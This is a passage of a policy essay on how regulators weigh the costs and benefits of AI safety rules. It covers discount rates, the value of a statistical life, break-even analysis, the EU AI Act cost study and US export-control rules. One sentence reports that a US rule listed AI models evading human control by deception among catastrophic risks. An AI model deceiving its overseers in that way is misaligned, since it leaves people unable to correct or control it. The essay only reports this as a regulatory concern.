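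The discount rate has little effect on costs like these, because companies pay most of them early. Over ten years, set-up and maintenance cost between €694,000 and €831,000 at 7 percent, and between €834,000 and €971,000 at 2 percent. Moving from 7 to 2 percent raises the cost by a fifth at most, but makes the example rule's benefit more than four times as large.

The benefits could easily have exceeded these costs. At the OECD's VSL for the EU, preventing one death would offset ten years of such costs for five or six companies. But the study gave no figure for benefits, so supporters of the Act had nothing from it to set against the costs that critics could quote.

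Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment, and they want readers to treat the two documents as separate sources.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models, so the Commission had little reason to consider an AI catastrophe when it assessed the proposal. Lawmakers added the rules on systemic risk, the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe, during the negotiations that followed.

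### The American reporting rule

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, proposed a reporting rule for AI developers (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have applied to any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planned to within six months, and to owners of very large computing clusters. These companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer questions about their security and safety test results.

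The rule's definitions cover several ways in which AI could kill large numbers of people. A model could find and exploit software flaws automatically, evade human control by deception, or help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons. The bureau described these dangers without estimating their probability or the number of deaths. It based the rule on a law about defence production, so much of its argument is about whether the armed forces can rely on AI products.

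The only cost in the published proposal is 5,000 hours of paperwork a year across all companies. The bureau thought zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. The bureau gave no dollar figure or discount rate, although the guidance then in force set a default rate of 2 percent. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, before the bureau issued a final version.

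### The chip export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The bureau warned that better AI would let malicious actors pose "profound risks" to national security, for instance by making chemical and biological weapons easier to build. It also expected AI to widen access to healthcare, education and food if trustworthy organisations used it.

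A strict limit on chips reduces both the danger and the benefits, so a cost-benefit analyst would have tried to put the two effects in the same unit. The bureau compared them only in words, so nobody can tell from its explanation how large a danger would have justified a limit twice as strict, or how small a danger would have justified no limit.

The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026 and brought in narrower controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

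The bureau again describes the danger in words rather than numbers, listing more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. In its briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects "major implications for a broad set of industries".

| Rule | Default discount rate at the time | Treatment of large-scale AI harm |
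|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act proposal, 2021 | 4% | Absent from the cost study |
| US reporting rule, proposed 2024 | 2% | Described in words |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 2% | Described in words |
| US remote access rule, November 2026 | 3% and 7% | Described in words |

The three American documents date from before and after the discount rate changed from 2 percent back to 3 and 7 percent, but the change did not affect how any of them described the danger.

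### How rules avoid a full analysis

Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to quantify costs and benefits in detail, and to compare alternatives, mainly when a rule would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The threshold was $200 million between April 2023 and January 2025. OMB also reviews smaller rules as "significant" if they raise new legal or policy issues, but these generally do not need a full cost-benefit analysis.

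The reporting rule was significant, but its 5,000 hours of paperwork cost far less than $200 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also recorded the Diffusion Rule as significant. The government's agenda of planned rules listed that rule's repeal as "Other Significant", the category below the one that triggers a full analysis.

The threshold covers benefits as well as costs, so a rule can reach it by reducing the risk of catastrophe. At $10 million per death averted, a rule reaches $100 million if it prevents ten expected deaths in a single year, which it would do by cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by one in a million. An agency that leaves this benefit out is much more likely to conclude that the rule falls below the threshold and that it need not estimate the danger.

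The order also does not cover rules about military or foreign affairs functions, except those on importing and exporting non-defence goods. The bureau's chip rules can therefore count as significant even though their purpose is national security.

The cost limits in Executive Order 14192 do not apply to minor rules. For example, in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which is unrelated to AI, was "not significant" and so did not count as a regulatory action under that order.

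Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. But GAO, which audits the government for Congress, notes that Congress sometimes tells agencies to skip this step, and that agencies can skip it for good cause, such as a natural disaster. Export-control law also lets the bureau skip it.

Both chip rules took effect before the public could comment, but the bureau gave companies until May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, partly so that they could comment first. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, and comments are open until January 2027. A rule that takes effect immediately gives buyers no time to stock up on chips, as they could with 60 days' warning. But nobody outside the government can challenge its reasoning until companies are already complying.

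None of these procedures applies to laws that Congress or a state legislature passes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, for example, did not need an OMB review.

### Break-even analysis

OMB's 2003 and 2023 circulars both offer break-even analysis for benefits that nobody can estimate. The analyst works out how much a rule must lower a risk to cover its cost, and officials judge whether a reduction that large is plausible. The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for rules against terrorism, where the chance of an attack is also hard to estimate.

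For a catastrophe in a known year, the formula is:

p = C × (1 + r)^t / (N × VSL)

Here p is the break-even cut in the probability of the catastrophe, C is the cost today, r is the discount rate, t is the number of years until the catastrophe, and N is the number of people it would kill. For the example rule, the formula gives the earlier break-even cuts of 0.15 percentage points at a 7 percent discount rate, 0.049 at 3 percent and 0.036 at 2 percent.

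These numbers mean little without a rough estimate of the original risk. The table shows what share of that risk the example rule would have to remove.

| Chance of the catastrophe in year 30 without the rule | Share to remove at 7% | Share to remove at 3% | Share to remove at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than all of it | 49% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.7% |

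Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could support the rule at any of these discount rates if it works even slightly, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should reject the rule at a 7 percent discount rate however well it works. For risk estimates in between, whether to support the rule can depend on the discount rate.

The top row is less pessimistic than it looks, because a real safety rule would probably lower the risk in more than one year. A 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe over a century would be about 0.1 percent in any one year. If the example rule lowered that risk equally in each of the next 30 years, it would break even by removing 1.6 percent of each year's risk at a 7 percent discount rate, or 0.9 percent at 2 percent. The discount rate matters much less here than it does for a catastrophe in year 30, because the danger might come at any time and many of the benefits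 therefore arrive early.

For cheap rules, the other defaults hardly matter either. If each hour of paperwork under the reporting rule cost $200, the total would be $1 million a year, which is worth a tenth of a death at $10 million each. The rule would break even if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people in the same year by 1 in 100 million. Even if the catastrophe were 30 years away and the analyst used a 7 percent discount rate, a cut of 1 in 13 million would be enough. The bureau could have included this calculation in a few lines, and it would have shown that the case for the rule depended on whether reporting does any good at all, not on knowing how dangerous AI is to within a factor of ten.

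Break-even analysis avoids the need to estimate the rule's effect, but any single threshold an agency reports still depends on value choices, such as which VSL to use and whose deaths to count. At a 3 percent discount rate, the example rule must cut the risk by 0.034 percentage points with the Department of Transportation's VSL, and by 0.16 points with the British one. If only American deaths count, and the victims are spread evenly across the world, the threshold with the $10 million VSL is 1.2 points.

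The method also assumes that a rule can only help, but a rule might also do harm. The bureau called the information it wanted from AI companies "extremely sensitive", and anyone who stole it might be able to do harm with it. Chip controls might slow a rival's dangerous projects, or push the rival to build its own chips outside American control. Suppose the example rule has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 0.05 points. The average cut is 0.04 points, so the rule passes at a 2 percent discount rate and fails at 3 percent. Officials who ask only whether a cut of 0.04 points is possible would miss the chance that the rule raises the risk.

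A further weakness is that the rule with the lowest threshold is not always the best one. The alternative rule from the last section, which costs $8 billion and has half the effect, needs to cut the risk by only 0.019 percentage points at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with 0.049 for the example rule. But if the alternative cuts the risk by 0.05 points and the example rule cuts it by 0.1, the example rule has the larger net benefit. To choose between them, officials should run the analysis on the difference between the two rules. The example rule's extra $12 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by at least another 0.029 points.

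## Who may set these values

Break-even analysis spares officials from estimating how well an AI rule would work, but they still need a discount rate and a value of a statistical life (VSL). These are mostly chosen by the White House in the United States and the Treasury in Britain, which can change the defaults without a vote in the legislature.

### Comment and peer review in the United States

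OMB published its draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023, took public comments, and asked eight outside experts to review it. Cordes, one of the eight, has published his answers to OMB's questions, the first two of which asked whether the recommendations and assumptions had support in peer-reviewed research. Such support is a good test of a growth forecast but a much weaker test of a rate of pure time preference (δ), because respectable research supports both zero and higher values. Cordes gave the draft "high marks" for its coverage of the literature but still thought OMB should reconsider the 1.7 percent rate.

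He thought a single figure of 1.7 percent gave a false impression of precision, and that some of OMB's data came from years when monetary policy was deliberately holding interest rates down. He suggested a default of about 3 percent, with 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives. OMB raised the rate to 2 percent and kept a single default. It kept the low rate and the income weights, the two features critics had attacked most, but gave the Ramsey rule less prominence and told agencies to treat results without income weights as their primary estimates.

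Cordes also cited Britain's 3.5 percent as an example of a higher rate, and gave its pure time preference as 1.5 percent. The Treasury's figure for pure time preference was 0.5 percent, and the remaining percentage point was L, its allowance for catastrophe. Since a specialist merged the two, an AI analyst who borrows the total could easily do the same.

President Trump's order of January 2025 undid the revision without a draft, a comment period or peer review. His defenders can answer that the 2003 version, which he restored, had already gone through public comment and peer review.

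### Britain's review

A Treasury minister appointed Freeman and Groom directly for the British review. The terms in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) gave them full authority over what they published, and the Treasury promised not to use its monthly progress meetings to influence their findings. The Treasury kept the power to decide which recommendations to adopt, and ministers accepted most of them.

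Anyone could take Freeman and Groom's survey, but they publicised it mainly to academics because the Treasury had told them to consult the academic community. They sent about 70 emails to economics, accounting and finance departments. In all, 404 people opened the survey, 112 answered at least one question, and 69 answered at least 20. Fewer than a tenth of respondents had their highest qualification outside economics, finance or accounting.

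The survey was only one source. Twenty academics, including the philosopher Paul Kelleher, joined expert panels, and Freeman held a workshop to hear from people outside economics. Officials from 20 public bodies attended meetings at the Treasury. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, sent its views by email.

The table combines each group's median answers into a discount rate, δ + μg + L, and applies it to the example rule. The medians come from separate questions, so a combined rate may not match any one person's view.

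| Group | People | δ | μ | g (next 10 years) | L | Combined rate | Benefit of the example rule today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | 9 | 0.10% | 1.4 | 1.5% | 1.00% | 3.20% | $38.9 billion |
| UK academics | 22 | 0.50% | 1.0 | 1.5% | 0.70% | 2.70% | $45.0 billion |
| Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis | 12 | 0.35% | 1.1 | 1.5% | 0.28% | 2.28% | $50.8 billion |
| Social media | 17 | 0.25% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.75% | 2.00% | $55.2 billion |
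| Government | 8 | 0.50% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.51% | $63.8 billion |

The government figure for L is strikingly different from the median of 0.85 percent for everyone else, but it is weak evidence. Only eight officials answered, and Freeman and Groom warn that some people may have typed 0.01 when they meant 1 percent. If the government median should have been 1 percent, that group's rate would be 2.5 percent and the benefit $47.7 billion.

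The experts and the UK academics arrive at similar discount rates before L is added, 2.2 and 2.0 percent, but they disagree about ethics. The experts' median δ is a fifth of the academics'. If the VSL rises enough to cancel the growth term, only δ still discounts future deaths, and preventing a death in 100 years counts for 90 percent as much as preventing one today on the experts' figure and 61 percent on the academics'. Averaging the final rates would hide this disagreement.

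Other answers also depended on who took the survey. None of the 11 invited experts who answered wanted a different discount rate for environmental projects, while 58 percent of respondents who came through social media did. Many respondents wanted a risk premium that varies between projects, but Freeman and Groom kept a single premium for nearly all projects because they thought the evidence was too thin.

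### What courts have said

Circular A-4 is an instruction from the president's staff to agencies. Executive Order 12866 includes a clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company therefore can't sue an agency merely for using a 3 percent discount rate where the circular calls for 7 percent.

A company or campaign group can challenge a rule based on these values in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious, and a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can be grounds for doing so if the agency relied on the analysis.

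In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos products, under a law that required more evidence than usual. One of its objections was that the EPA had discounted costs but not the lives saved, which made the comparison unfair. The judges accepted the EPA's 3 percent rate as in line with past interest rates. They also held that unquantified benefits can decide a close case but cannot make up for a large gap between costs and quantified benefits. An agency that imposed a $20 billion cost to prevent an AI catastrophe, but described the catastrophe only in words, might struggle under that reasoning.

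In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), by contrast, the court found it arbitrary for the agency to set fuel-economy standards for light trucks without putting any value on lower carbon emissions. The agency had left the value out because published estimates varied so widely, but the court reasoned that it was certainly not zero. Supporters of AI rules could use the same argument against an agency that leaves catastrophe out of its cost-benefit total. Their case would be harder, because the judges in 2008 had a range of published damage estimates, and some experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero.

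Suing over the value itself has not worked. In 2021, the Biden administration told agencies to value carbon emissions at discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. Louisiana and other states sued, partly because this left out the 7 percent rate in Circular A-4. A judge blocked the estimates in February 2022, but the appeals court suspended his order within weeks. It later dismissed the case because the states could not show that the estimates had harmed them before an agency used them in a particular rule.

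These appeals courts required agencies to be consistent and give reasons, but let them choose the rate. The chip rules lack even that check, because Congress exempted export controls from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Elected leaders

If two people can agree on every fact and still want different discount rates, the choice of rate is political, and voters should be able to remove whoever makes it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* also treats the rate as an ethical choice. Cordes takes a similar view of income weights and would leave them to decision-makers and the political process. Voters can also blame elected leaders either for an expensive rule or for a disaster that a rule would have prevented.

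Hardly any voters know what the discount rate is, so elections are a weak check on it. Leaders also have a reason to pick the rate that favours their programme. The Competitive Enterprise Institute suspected OMB of lowering the rate to make climate rules look better, and British ministers announced their cut as part of a plan to boost investment. Either rate may still be right, but the motive is a reason to publish the evidence before changing the rate.

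Frequent changes especially harm rules against distant risks. The United States will hold seven presidential elections before the example rule's catastrophe in year 30. If each change of party moved the discount rate between 2 and 7 percent, the rule would repeatedly pass and fail the cost-benefit test while nothing about AI changed, and developers might put off complying until the next election. Someone who cares most about democratic control can reply that a government should be free to change its mind about how much the future matters.

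### Independent experts

In Britain, the government gives the Bank of England an inflation target, and experts at the Bank set interest rates to meet it. If experts set the discount rate in the same way, ministers who want a particular project to pass could not change it. The experts would also know the evidence and notice mistakes such as counting growth twice.

The comparison works well for expected growth (g), which the Office for Budget Responsibility already forecasts independently, but badly for δ, because no elected body has told the experts how much future people should count. Choosing δ is closer to choosing the inflation target than to meeting it. A government could have experts estimate g and ministers publicly state δ and their reasons for it.

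Freeman and Groom give another reason not to worry much about letting experts set the whole discount rate. British departments mostly spend from fixed budgets, so a lower rate favours some projects over others without raising total spending, which elected politicians still control. But no departmental budget caps what a regulation costs companies. If AI companies pay the example rule's $20 billion, the discount rate can determine whether the rule goes ahead at all.

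### Legislatures and citizens' panels

A legislature can set the rate by law, as Congress did for federal water projects in 1974. Under its formula, the rate follows the average yield on long-term Treasury securities in the previous year and can move by no more than a quarter of a percentage point a year. That formula has stayed in place through every change of president since, including the reversal of 2025. Developers facing a safety rule whose benefits take decades to arrive might welcome the same stability.

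The formula has also kept its faults. It starts from yields that include inflation, while the Army Corps of Engineers, which plans most of the projects, leaves inflation out of the benefits. In the early 1980s, when Treasury yields went above 13 percent, the limit on yearly changes kept the water rate below 9 percent. Congress also let many projects it had authorised before 1969 keep an older, lower rate until construction was finished. An AI law might similarly favour particular companies.

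A citizens' panel would take the choice away from politicians with projects to protect. Organisers select members of the public at random, who hear evidence, debate for several days and make a decision. Ireland used a citizens' assembly on abortion before its 2018 referendum, so the method can handle a moral dispute. A panel would also help fill the gap in evidence about how much the public thinks future people should count.

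People's answers to such questions are easy to change, however. In the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad more than doubled after a prompt to consider long-term consequences. Whoever wrote the panel's briefing papers would strongly influence the result. Longer discussion might make the answers steadier, or only give the organisers more time to steer them.

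### Showing several values

Analysts could instead leave the choice to readers by reporting results at several discount rates, as US agencies do with 3 and 7 percent. Readers could then use the analysis without accepting an ethical view they reject.

Freeman and Groom, by contrast, advise the British Treasury to state one discount rate for each time period and level of risk, and to drop sensitivity analysis of that rate, in which analysts repeat the calculation at other rates. They do not object to analysts varying other inputs to find out which ones matter.

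Part of their case is mathematical. A present value is already an average over possible futures, so uncertainty about growth belongs in the single discount rate, and a second calculation at a higher rate may count the same risk twice. The pessimistic results for a programme's parts also don't sum to the pessimistic result for the whole, because the parts are less likely to all go badly than any one of them is. An analyst can therefore change the range by splitting the programme differently.

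They also doubt that officials know how to use the extra numbers. If a project passes at one discount rate and fails at another, two departments may make different decisions on the same evidence. One government respondent questioned whether officials had applied the Treasury's old second calculation, which set δ to zero, consistently or effectively. Freeman and Groom looked for evidence that the practice helps and found none.

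These arguments are strong when the uncertainty is about facts. But Freeman and Groom accept that averaging can't settle a disagreement over δ, or over whether to use time preference or opportunity cost. They argue that the Treasury is better placed to choose than the analyst of a single project. That is a reason for the Treasury to set the default, but a weaker reason to withhold the other results from a minister, or from a member of the public who disagrees with the Treasury.

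Combining the ends of the ranges they consider plausible for δ, μ, g and the rare-disaster term, and adding the 1 percent risk premium, gives a discount rate from 1 to about 4.1 percent. The example rule's benefit then falls from $74.2 billion at the lowest rate to $29.7 billion at the highest, so the rule passes at every rate and reporting only one does no harm. If the rule cost $40 billion, it would pass by $1.2 billion at 3 percent but fail above about 3.1 percent. An official who saw only the 3 percent result would not know that a slightly higher rate would reverse it.

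Reporting a range doesn't remove the problem of who chooses, because somebody has to pick the range, and two ranges that give opposite results can each look like a thorough test. At the rates Cordes suggested for OMB, 2 to 5 percent, the benefit runs from $55.2 billion to $23.1 billion and the rule always passes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute recommended 5.6 percent as the low end for displaced investment and 10 to 20 percent as the upper bound. If the whole cost displaces investment, the benefit at those rates runs from $19.5 billion to $0.4 billion and the rule always fails.

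A break-even rate avoids this. For the example rule it is 5.5 percent, and readers can compare that with the rate they think is right. Officials would need to add only one number next to the Treasury's result, and everyone would calculate it the same way. The method works less well for a project such as a nuclear power station, which has large costs at both the start and the end and can have two break-even rates. It also covers only the discount rate, so analysts would need another threshold for the VSL.

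The IFoA went further, asking that every project show a result without the growth term and that the Treasury consider removing the time preference rate from the main calculation for transformational projects. Freeman and Groom rejected both ideas. Removing the growth term lowers the old 3.5 percent rate to 1.5 percent and adds $28.4 billion to the example rule's benefit, which ministers would want to know if they expect future people to be no richer than we are.

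### People who have no vote

One respondent to the British survey pointed out that officials apply discount rates to people who do not exist yet and have no say in the rates, even for policies only 20 years ahead. In the example, everyone under 30 when the catastrophe happens is unborn today, and they would be roughly 4 million of the 10 million victims if it kills people of all ages at the same rate.

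None of the procedures above gives future generations a vote, but some give them an advocate. Philosophers and economists on an expert panel can argue for a δ of zero. Under Freeman and Groom's proposal, ministers would see the undiscounted effects year by year, which would make harm to later generations harder to miss but would not oblige anyone to act on it. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse five years later. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to take part in planning workshops as if they were living in 2060.

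Any such spokesperson is a living person whose opinions nobody can check against what future people would want. This matters little if the question is whether people born in 2040 would want to avoid being killed in 2056. It matters far more for extinction, where the spokesperson would have to decide whether people who would never be born have interests to represent. Philosophers disagree about that, and appointing a commissioner would not settle it.

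Foreigners alive today have no vote on American or British defaults either, although their governments can object. An analyst can show how many of the deaths a rule prevents are among foreigners and people not yet born, without choosing a weight for either group. Of the 10,000 deaths the example rule prevents, about 400 would be of Americans and about 4,000 would be of people of all nationalities who have not been born yet.
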